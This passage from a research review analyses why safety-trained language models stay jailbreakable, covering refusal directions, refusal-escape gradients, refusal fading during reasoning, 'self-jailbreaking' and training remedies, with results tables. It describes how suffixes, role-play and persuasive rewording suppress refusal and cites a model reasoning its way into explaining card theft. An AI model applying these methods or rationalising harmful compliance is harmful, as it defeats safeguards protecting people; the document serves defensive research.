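They did this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along $r$ from every vector largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 7% of a standard set of direct requests before the removal and 79% after it. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

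Such a fragile mechanism can arise without reward error. Arditi and colleagues classify seven of the models as having learned safety through preference optimisation and six through fine-tuning alone, and refusal depended on a single direction in both groups. An ordinary attacker cannot edit a model's vectors, but Arditi and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that adversarial suffixes in prompts have a similar effect, suppressing the refusal direction.

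Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions in every model tested, and any mixture of the directions in a set controlled refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

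Removing the safety direction had a narrower effect. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in several other categories. A single direction therefore controls safety refusals well, but it is not the whole mechanism behind refusal. Researchers still use single directions. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one for each layer of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

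### Recognising harm without refusing

A low refusal signal could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but complies anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish these cases in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vector at the last token of the user's instruction mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while the vector a few tokens later, just before the response, mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

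To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals were different, the researchers asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Strengthening the harmfulness signal on a harmless prompt changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin.

Zhao and colleagues then found that, in successful jailbreaks, adversarial suffixes and role-play templates lowered the refusal signal, but the models sometimes still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A detector that used only the harmfulness signal caught 91% to 100% of the successful suffix attacks, depending on the model, but only 42% to 75% of the persuasive ones.

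Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, put more weight on perceived harm. Effective jailbreaks lowered it in most of the four open models they studied, but they found no clear relation between the size of the drop and the success rate. One of their measurements used the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a refusal signal, so it may have picked up refusal as well as perceived harm.

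Ball and colleagues also computed a vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference between the disguised and direct versions of the same requests. Subtracting one type's vector stopped most successful jailbreaks of other types, including types from the other of Wei and colleagues' two categories. On average, success fell from 100% to 14% or less, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 57% to 71%.

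This suggests that competing objectives and mismatched generalisation cause a similar internal change. But subtracting such a vector also moves the model's internal state back toward the one produced by direct requests, which the model refuses. The experiment may show only that a stronger push toward refusal stops most jailbreaks.

### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, ask why an attacker can change a prompt so that the model no longer refuses it, even though the prompt keeps its harmful meaning. They represent the prompt as a list of input vectors, $X$, which the attacker can change by small amounts. Let $Y$ be a direction in the model's final vectors that separates answering from refusing, and let $J(X)$ be the matrix of derivatives of those final vectors with respect to the input. Then $J(X)^*Y$, where $J(X)^*$ is the transpose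 of $J(X)$, is the input change that moves the model toward answering most quickly.

Some input changes also affect how harmful the prompt is to the model. Chen and colleagues write $U(X)$ for the set of directions that do so, and define the refusal-escape direction as what is left after removing them:

$$R(X) = P_{U(X)^\perp}\big(J(X)^*Y\big).$$

Suppose the model represented a prompt with only two coordinates, harm and tone, and the change that moved it toward answering most quickly was $(-3, 1)$. Setting the harm coordinate of this change to zero leaves $(0, 1)$, so an attacker can push the model toward answering by changing the tone alone. If the original change were $(-3, 0)$, nothing would be left, and no small change could weaken the refusal without lowering the prompt's harm coordinate.

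Chen and colleagues trace this direction to the parts of the network that produce it. Working backwards from the last layer, they separate the harm-related part of the derivative from the rest and record what each component adds to the rest. This gives

$$R = S_{\text{norm}} + S_{\text{attn}} + S_{\text{mlp}} + S_{\text{res}} + S_{\text{end}}.$$

The first four terms come from normalisation (rescaling vectors), attention (moving information between tokens), the feed-forward layers (processing each token separately) and the residual connections (adding each layer's input to its output). The last term, the terminal source, comes from the part of $Y$ that the model's harm-related signals cannot account for at the end of the network. The equation is exact because it follows from the chain rule. It shows where a refusal-escape direction comes from, but not how large it must be in a trained model.

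### The conditional trade-off

The contributions from normalisation, residual connections and the terminal source vanish only under special conditions. Otherwise, the attention and feed-forward layers have to cancel them on harmful prompts while still producing useful answers to benign ones. Chen and colleagues prove that if these two tasks require different functions, no single set of weights can do both exactly.

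The proof assumes that the relevant functions are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. If two such functions on a connected region are equal on some small open part of it, they are equal on the whole region. For example, a polynomial that equals $x^2$ between 0 and 1 equals $x^2$ everywhere, so it cannot equal $x$ between 2 and 3.

The theorem depends largely on requiring an exact match. A polynomial can come within 0.001 of $x^2$ on the first interval and of $x$ on the second, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that is nearly safe and nearly as useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that weakening refusal-escape directions may be enough in practice, and they do not prove that the two jobs require different functions in any real model.

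The result also requires that, for small changes to the input, perceived harm depends only on the directions in $U(X)$. The harmful and benign prompts must also lie in one connected region where the functions are analytic. In a network with hard switches, such as one that routes tokens to different submodels, the region ends wherever a switch flips.

Chen and colleagues tested five attacks on five open models. For each combination, they used 100 pairs, each with a refused prompt and a disguised version that the model answered. They moved the input vectors in a straight line from the refused prompt to the disguised one. Nearly all of the measured shift toward answering lay along refusal-escape directions, and the terminal source contributed most consistently.

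Much of this agreement may come from how they chose $U(X)$. They had no independent measure of perceived harm, so they used the derivative at the original harmful prompt. Any change at a token position the attack added then counts as preserving the harmful meaning, even though persuasive text can lower perceived harm. Chen and colleagues call for independent measures and for comparisons with failed attacks.

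### Refusal that fades during reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied models that reason before answering. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would refuse, then applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the classifier's refusal score rose, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models had little or no drop.

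Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Switching off some of these heads brought attack success below 10%. Forcing the models to answer after less reasoning also made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Fine-tuning on the 700 safety examples where the score fell furthest had nearly as much effect as training on about 40,000. These results suggest that the models already had most of what they needed in order to refuse.

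The high score before the drop is harder to interpret. The classifier's training examples were refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to other prompts, so it could have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead of an upcoming refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguish recognising harm from refusing, and the models may have recognised harm all along without ever being about to refuse.

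Two of the models with this drop learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning. That stage used no rewards, although the model they imitated had been trained partly with rewards.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied safety-trained models before and after further training on subjects such as mathematics and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 direct requests before the further training, and to between 60% and 95% after it. Even after the further training, the models classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when asked.

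The models often reasoned their way into complying, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Such reasoning accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. In one 7-billion-parameter model, sentences like this tended to lower the perceived-harm signal and raise a signal for compliance. Raising the perceived-harm signal again could restore refusals.

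These failures show that a model can stop refusing harmful requests without any reward error during the later training, although they involve direct requests rather than jailbreaks. Some of the models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone, and a reward for correct answers can be right on every training problem without covering how the model should treat a harmful request. Adding as few as 50 safety examples to one model's training brought its refusal rate above 95%, so the lack of such examples seems to matter more than any wrong score.

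### Rival causes or the same cause seen from inside?

A reward error can affect a jailbreak only by changing the policy's weights, and therefore its internal signals. If disguising a request lowers the refusal signal, that explains how the model came to comply, but not how training produced that weakness.

Suppose a model refuses whenever $3h - k$ is positive, where $h$ is perceived harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and $k$ is the number of extra instructions in the prompt. It refuses a fully harmful request with no extra instructions but answers the same request with four. The model might have learned this rule because the reward model overrated following instructions, or from harmless prompts with correct rewards if no harmful request in training came with many instructions. Both histories could produce the same weights, in which case examining the network would not show which one occurred.

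Mismatched generalisation competes with reward error as a cause of jailbreaks because, if it is the cause, correct scores on the training prompts would not have prevented the failure. Refusal directions and late suppression are compatible with both causes. So are Chen and colleagues' refusal-escape directions, which are defined without reference to a reward.

Correcting a reward model's errors on one disguise and retraining the policy would help to separate the causes. Suppose refusals and the refusal signal then recovered on new requests in that disguise, but not after the same training with the original scores. This would show that the reward errors were a cause and that they acted by weakening the refusal signal. If the policy still failed to refuse the new requests, the cause would be how it learns or generalises.

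Persuasive rewording is a good place to look for such errors, because it can weaken the harmfulness signal inside a chat model, and a reward model built from a similar base may fail in the same way. Adversarial suffixes and role-play templates often leave that signal intact, so a reward model with similar representations would have the information it needs to prefer the refusal. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that seven of ten reward models usually ranked the refusal first under role-play templates. Researchers could test the idea by measuring the harmfulness signal in the reward model and the policy on the same disguised prompts.

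## What happens to jailbreaks when the reward, the prompts or the objective is changed?

If a reward error causes a jailbreak, correcting the reward and retraining should stop it, even with the same prompts and objective. If the cause is a gap in the training prompts, or an objective that leaves harmful answers likely, a better reward alone should change little. Researchers have altered the reward, the prompts and the objective, but some did not attack the resulting model, and several changed more than one of the three at once.

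### Reward models that resist rewording

Ordinary training doesn't link a reward model's scores on a disguised prompt to its scores on the direct version. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, in addition to fitting the usual labels. If jailbreaks come from reward errors on reworded requests, a policy trained with this reward model should be harder to jailbreak.

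The table gives the model's accuracy on safety pairs before and after the alterations in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained a model by simply adding paraphrases to its training data.

| Reward model | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Paraphrases added to the data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
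| Trained for consistent scores | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |

The consistent model lost less accuracy than the standard model when the text changed, but it was less accurate on both kinds of pair. A reward model can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every response the same score. The training did help with paraphrases, the alteration it targeted. It reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.8 points to 3.9, leaving accuracy on paraphrases at about 75% instead of 73%.

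Wu and colleagues also aligned one language model with the consistent reward model and another with the standard one. The first model's answers won up to 59% of comparisons with the second's. These comparisons measure the quality of the answers, and a model can write better answers without being harder to jailbreak.

Pathmanathan and Huang retrained reward models on their own failures, but their results also leave open whether fewer attacks would succeed against the policy. They took the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best (about 2,100 pairs for the Anthropic data), on the grounds that these influence it most, and searched for variants that it scored wrongly. After they added corrected versions to the training set, the reward models generally lost less accuracy on responses that were padded or had their harmful words misspelt. Policies trained on the new reward models wrote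 text that was about as readable, useful and varied as before.

### Replacing the score for harm

A more direct test is to change the reward, train a policy on it and count the harmful responses. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) did this in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, changing the reward and the objective separately.

They started from Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that learns two scores, a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a cost $c$ for harm. The goal is to maximise reward while keeping the policy's average cost below a limit $d$. Training maximises $r - \lambda(c - d)$ and repeatedly adjusts the weight $\lambda$. The policy therefore learns from the combined score $r - \lambda c$, so an error in the cost model is also an error in the policy's reward.

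Safe-RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons between responses and from labels that mark each response safe or unsafe. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. Pandit and colleagues show that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and make the model classify a safe response as unsafe just because another response was safer. They replace it with a cost model that learns from labels alone. They also replace the objective with one that fixes $\lambda$ at 20 and applies the penalty only when the average cost is over the limit.

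They trained a policy with each combination and gave it 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. People and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, judged by people | Safe, judged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Old | New | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Old | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| New | New | 91.5% | 93.5% |

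With the old objective, replacing the cost model removed 28 of the 86 unsafe responses. This supports the reward explanation, because the rest of the training stayed the same. Replacing only the objective removed 21. With one response per prompt, this difference is too small to show which change mattered more. Together the two changes removed 69, well over the sum of their separate effects. A test on prompts from Pandit and colleagues' own collection had the same pattern: 64.0% of responses were safe with neither change, 70.3% and 75.3% with one change, and 93.6% with both.

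It is less clear what was wrong with the old cost model. On 1,000 labelled responses, it caught all 534 unsafe ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A version of the new model trained on the same data caught 526 of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. The old model's main fault was excessive caution, but its errors would explain jailbreaks only if it were too lenient with harmful answers.

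Excessive caution could still cause harm by shrinking the gap between the costs assigned to refusing and complying. In Pandit and colleagues' examples, the old model assigned a cost of 0.70 to a refusal and 0.84 to an answer that people judged unsafe, while the new model assigned 0.35 and 0.99. The refusal and the unsafe answer were responses to different prompts, so this is only weak evidence, but gaps of roughly this size would explain why the two changes worked so much better together.

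Suppose a harmful answer earns 3 points more for helpfulness than a refusal does, and its cost is higher by 0.1 under the old cost model and by 0.5 under the new one. If the cost weight $\lambda$ is 5, the harmful answer loses 0.5 points under the old model and 2.5 under the new one, so it has the higher combined score under both. If $\lambda$ is 20, it loses 2 points under the old model and 10 under the new one, so the refusal has the higher combined score only under the new model.

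The example also shows that changing the objective partly changed the reward. A larger $\lambda$ gives harm more weight against helpfulness, which is the remedy implied by the theory of competing objectives, but it also widens the total reward gap relative to the KL penalty. Pandit and colleagues' trials with other weights fit this. Many jailbreak responses stayed unsafe when $\lambda$ was between 3 and 10. At 30, the cost model rated every response safe, but the policy also stopped giving some helpful answers.

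Several things limit how far these results apply to jailbreaks. The new cost model started from Llama 2 chat, which already had safety training, and learned from 2,500 examples that included jailbreaks. Pandit and colleagues wrote 200 of the prompts in their collection in the style of JailbreakBench. These are legitimate ways to improve a reward, but the gain might be smaller on a disguise that nobody anticipated. Some of the prompts were also hardly disguised. One of their examples of a jailbreak just asks for a description of how to launder money through a business, and a policy that answers it has failed at ordinary safety.

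Much of the gain may also be possible without a better cost model. People compared the new policy with one trained by a stepwise form of DPO and judged the new policy more harmless on 554 prompts and less harmless on 509, with 109 ties.

### What the guarantee covers

The word "certifiable" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about the new objective. Let $v$ be the amount by which the trained policy $\hat\pi$ exceeds the cost limit, and let $\pi^*$ be the most helpful policy that stays within it. Without the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ pays nothing for cost, and $\hat\pi$ must score at least as well after paying $\lambda v$. If $J_r$ is average helpfulness, then

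$$J_r(\hat\pi) - \lambda v \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\hat\pi) - J_r(\pi^*)}{\lambda}.$$

If helpfulness scores span 10 points and $\lambda$ is 20, the policy can exceed the limit by at most 0.5, which is a loose guarantee on a cost scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee also applies only to the learned cost averaged over the training prompts, so an attacker can still look for a response that the cost model misjudges or a prompt that hardly affects the average.

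Researchers could remove reward error from the experiment by treating one fixed scoring model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues did in their study of over-optimisation. They would train a policy directly on that model and then try to jailbreak it. Reward error could not explain any response that the scoring model rates as harmful. Comparing this policy with a second one, trained on an imperfect copy of the scoring model, would show how many more jailbreaks the copying errors cause.

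### Rewards from written rules

Written rules can replace some of the judgements that a reward model would otherwise infer from comparisons. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), the rules are short propositions about a response, such as whether it apologises, threatens the user or criticises the user's values. The propositions that count in a response's favour depend on whether the developers want a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or an answer. A person who asks about suicide, for instance, should get a sympathetic refusal.

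If errors in the learned reward explain jailbreaks, using rules should help, because developers can inspect and correct a rule more easily than a network's score. One proposition covers whether a response adds anything to a brief refusal. Checking this could catch a response that apologises and then explains how to break into the email account, which a reward model might miss if it had learned to score only the opening.

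But the rules depend on an earlier decision about what response the prompt calls for. If a disguised request is mistaken for one that deserves an answer, the rules will reward answering it. The paper reports how accurately models of different sizes judge the propositions, but this accuracy, like the results of the reward model tests, doesn't measure resistance to attack.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced in 2025, makes the reward depend less on that first decision. Earlier training taught the model to either comply or refuse, but safe-completion training rewards the most helpful response that stays within safety limits. This could help with the self-described security consultant who asks how attackers break into email accounts. As before, a full answer is worth 1 point if the sender is honest and −20 if the sender is a criminal. If we now assume that 10% of senders are criminals,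 a full answer averages −1.1 points and a refusal scores 0. A general answer about defences, worth 0.5 with an honest sender and −1 with a criminal, averages 0.35 and is the best of the three.

With safe-completion training, the model no longer has to guess correctly who is asking, so the reward explanation and the competing-objectives explanation both predict some reduction in jailbreaks. The training also changes which responses the model practises writing. A fall in jailbreaks would therefore not show that the old reward was wrong.

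### Training on disguised prompts

Mismatched generalisation predicts that adding disguised prompts to training will reduce jailbreaks even if the reward stays the same. The reward explanation predicts this only where the reward model already scores refusing above complying. Where it scores the harmful answer higher, more training on disguised prompts should make the policy more likely to give that answer.

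The self-play experiment by Liu and colleagues is close to a clean test because the same judge scored both copies of their model. The copy trained against a learning attacker failed on about half as many disguised prompts as the copy trained on fixed ones, so the judge must have scored enough of the attacker's prompts correctly to teach the model to refuse. The model had originally failed on those prompts because it had never been trained on them, not because of the judge's ranking. The judge's errors could still explain some of the remaining failures.

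An attacker that learns also changes how often the policy is trained on its own mistakes. A policy that rarely begins a harmful answer has few to learn from, but if the attacker finds prompts that work 20% of the time, a run with 100,000 responses includes 20,000 harmful ones. Adversarial training therefore addresses shallow alignment as well as gaps in the training prompts, and the improvement could come from either.

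To measure generalisation, developers have to test on kinds of disguise that they left out of training, not just on new prompts. Pandit and colleagues, for example, tested their policy on 120 jailbreak prompts that it had not seen, and only 14 of its responses were unsafe, against 98 for Safe-RLHF. But the prompts came from the same collection as the cost model's training data, and the responses were scored by that same cost model, which the policy had in effect been trained to satisfy.

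GPT-6 Astra's improvement against attackers unlike those in its training is some evidence that resistance carries over to new attacks. But successive frontier models differ in many ways, so adversarial training may not have caused the improvement. A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model, leave a different family of disguises out of each copy's training, and attack each copy with the family left out.

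### A safer reference policy

The KL penalty can preserve harmful answers when the reference policy is very likely to give them. Su and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the reward model out of it. Their method, E-DPO, is ordinary DPO with one change. For each harmful training prompt $x$, the reference policy sees a version $x_s$ that begins with a request to follow ethical standards, while the policy in training still sees $x$. The optimal policy becomes

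$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x_s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose the reference policy refuses a disguised request once in 10,000 tries, but once in 100 when the safety text comes first. If the reward correctly scores refusals 1 higher than harmful answers and $\beta = 0.1$, adding the safety text lowers the optimal policy's rate of harmful answers from 31% to 0.45%.

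Su and colleagues applied both methods to the same fine-tuned model, using the same preference data. The averages below cover direct requests and ten kinds of attack.

| Model | HarmBench, average success | AdvBench, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.47% | 40.09% |
| DPO | 42.00% | 28.40% |
| E-DPO | 36.95% | 20.89% |

These results are from 2024 and come from a small open model. E-DPO gave about an eighth fewer harmful answers than DPO on HarmBench and about a quarter fewer on AdvBench. On AdvBench, neither model answered any direct requests, so the whole improvement was against attacks. The size of the improvement varied widely by attack. The success rate of one automated search for adversarial text fell from 39% to 15%, while that of persuasive rewording stayed at 4%. On HarmBench, harmful answers to direct requests also fell, from 27.5% to 23.5%, so part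 of the improvement there was in ordinary safety rather than resistance to attacks.

The gain fits the argument about the KL penalty, but a change of reward could have produced it too. The same optimal policy can be written with the original reference policy and a different reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[r(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]\right).$$

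The added term is a bonus for responses that the safety text makes more likely. In the example above, it gives a refusal about 0.46 points more than a harmful answer. We would expect this result whether the reference policy was too permissive or the learned reward gap was too small.

E-DPO also uses information that DPO lacks, because GPT-3.5 first marks which training prompts are harmful. This labeling seems to matter, since applying the safety text to every prompt made the model less safe. E-DPO did slightly worse than DPO on general ability, scoring 6.6 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, against 6.8 for DPO and 6.3 for the model before preference training.

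### Practice at recovering

If jailbreaks work because a model can't stop once it has begun a harmful answer, the remedy is to train it to stop. The reward-error explanation gives no reason to expect this training to help, because it can work by imitation alone, without a learned reward.

Lyu and colleagues showed that inserting harmful text into a refusal can turn the whole response harmful, and they adapted this attack for training. They insert pieces of a harmful answer at random places in a refusal and pick the version that the current model is most likely to continue harmfully. The model then learns to return to the refusal from that point. The idea of choosing the worst case at each step comes from adversarial training in image recognition, where a network trains on the distorted pictures on which it makes the largest errors.

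They report that the trained model resisted inserted text better and remained competitive with other methods against supplied openings and several common jailbreaks. Shallow alignment would explain the first result, but so would better coverage, since ordinary safety data rarely includes partly harmful responses. The second result matters more for jailbreaks because most attackers can change only the prompt, but "competitive" is a modest claim.

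Recovery training should help most when a disguise works by getting the model to open its reply agreeably. It should help less with persuasive rewording, which can weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. If that signal is too weak, nothing prompts the model to switch to a refusal.

Bach and colleagues amplified the effect of a model's existing safety training, without retraining it, and this stopped most attacks that supply the opening of the model's response. Much of what the model needed to recover from such an opening was therefore already in its weights.

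### Imitation, reasoning and preferences

Each experiment so far compares one new method with its own baseline. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on the same three base models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The first was supervised fine-tuning on safe responses. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, a preference method that raises the odds of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one, without a reference policy or a separate reward model.

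They attacked the models with 2,000 disguised prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT prompts present harmful requests directly and in six disguises, including role-play and simple encodings. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful response.

| Training | Llama, WildJailbreak | Llama, StrongREJECT | Gemma, WildJailbreak | Gemma, StrongREJECT | Qwen, WildJailbreak | Qwen, StrongREJECT |
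|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 59.1% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 31.0% | 35.3% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 38.6% | 7.9% | 36.6% | 4.3% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 3.8% |

All nine trained models still gave some harmful responses to disguised prompts. None was trained with a separate reward model or a KL penalty, so neither is necessary for this kind of failure. The rates don't show how many of the same requests each model refused when the requests were made directly, so some of the failures may not be jailbreaks in the strict sense.

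Reasoning cut Llama's failures on StrongREJECT from 34.3% to 6.7% but made little or no difference on WildJailbreak. Since neither version used a reward model, the improvement can't come from correcting one. It could come from better generalisation or from moving the decision to refuse later in the output. Hu and colleagues also found that training on reasoning made Llama-2-7B much safer. The two results are not fully independent, because Nguyen and colleagues used training data provided by Hu's group.

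ORPO did best in every column. It learns from full harmful answers as well as safe ones, so it can make harmful text less likely well beyond the opening, which is the remedy suggested by research on shallow alignment. It also generalised strikingly well, since Gemma's rate on WildJailbreak fell from 59.1% to 3.4% even though the safety data were quite different from the disguised prompts used in testing.

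However, ORPO also had different training data. The other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the safety prompts to the original dataset and trained on 11,179 prompts. ORPO's advantage could come from the objective, the harmful examples or a larger share of safety data.

ORPO's resistance to jailbreaks did not come from refusing everything. After ORPO, Llama refused 34.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Gemma 31.6% and Qwen 32.0%, all lower than after plain fine-tuning. Those rates are still high, since Gemma refused only 0.8% after training with reasoning.

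Nguyen and colleagues also found that, inside all three models, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. Yet the models trained with ORPO resisted attacks much better than the plainly fine-tuned ones. Evidently, two models can represent refusal in similar directions and still differ greatly in how easily a disguised request gets past it.

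In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, pushing internal vectors toward refusal cut failures on WildJailbreak by 18.8 points at the middle layers where the refusal direction was strongest, but by only 5.8 points at the layers with the most direct effect on the response. The model could therefore have refused many of the requests it answered. In Llama, the same kind of push damaged general ability, reducing accuracy on a knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5% at a low strength and to zero at a higher one.

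Frontier developers combine several of these changes. OpenAI's deliberative alignment first trains a model on examples of reasoning that apply written safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning in which a judge that can read the rules provides the reward. A gain in jailbreak resistance could come from the reasoning, the examples or a more accurate reward. Developers could separate these effects by withholding the rules from the judge in one training run and dropping the reasoning examples in another.

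### Interventions and explanations

The last column of the table lists other possible causes of jailbreaks that each change may also have affected. Where a cause is listed, a fall in attack success does not show whether reward errors or that other cause explains the jailbreaks.

| Change | Explanation that predicts a benefit | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent scores for paraphrases (Wu and colleagues) | Reward error | Smaller loss of reward accuracy; better answers | Lower accuracy on the original safety pairs |
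| Retraining on the reward model's failures (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Reward error | Smaller loss of reward accuracy; answers about as good | Coverage of unusual responses |
| New cost model (Pandit and colleagues) | Reward error | Unsafe responses fell from 43% to 29% | Starting model, training data and loss, all within the reward |
| Fixed penalty for harm (Pandit and colleagues) | Competing objectives | Unsafe responses fell from 43% to 32.5% | Size of the reward gap relative to the KL penalty |
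| Written rules (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*) | Reward error | Accuracy of the graders | Who or what decides that a prompt calls for refusal |
| A learning attacker in place of fixed prompts (Liu and colleagues) | Mismatched generalisation | 27% failure on disguised prompts, against 51% | Shallow alignment, because harmful responses became common in training |
| Safer reference policy (Su and colleagues) | Probability left by the KL penalty | HarmBench from 42.0% to 36.95%; AdvBench from 28.4% to 20.89% | Equivalent to a larger reward gap; extra labels for harmful prompts |
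| Recovery from inserted text (Lyu and colleagues) | Shallow alignment | Better resistance to inserted text | Mismatched generalisation, through wider coverage |
| Reasoning added to fine-tuning (Nguyen and colleagues) | Mismatched generalisation | StrongREJECT from 34.3% to 6.7% for Llama; WildJailbreak nearly unchanged | Shallow alignment, because the decision comes later |
| ORPO in place of fine-tuning (Nguyen and colleagues) | Shallow alignment | WildJailbreak from 47.8% to 21.8% for Llama | Amount and kind of safety data |
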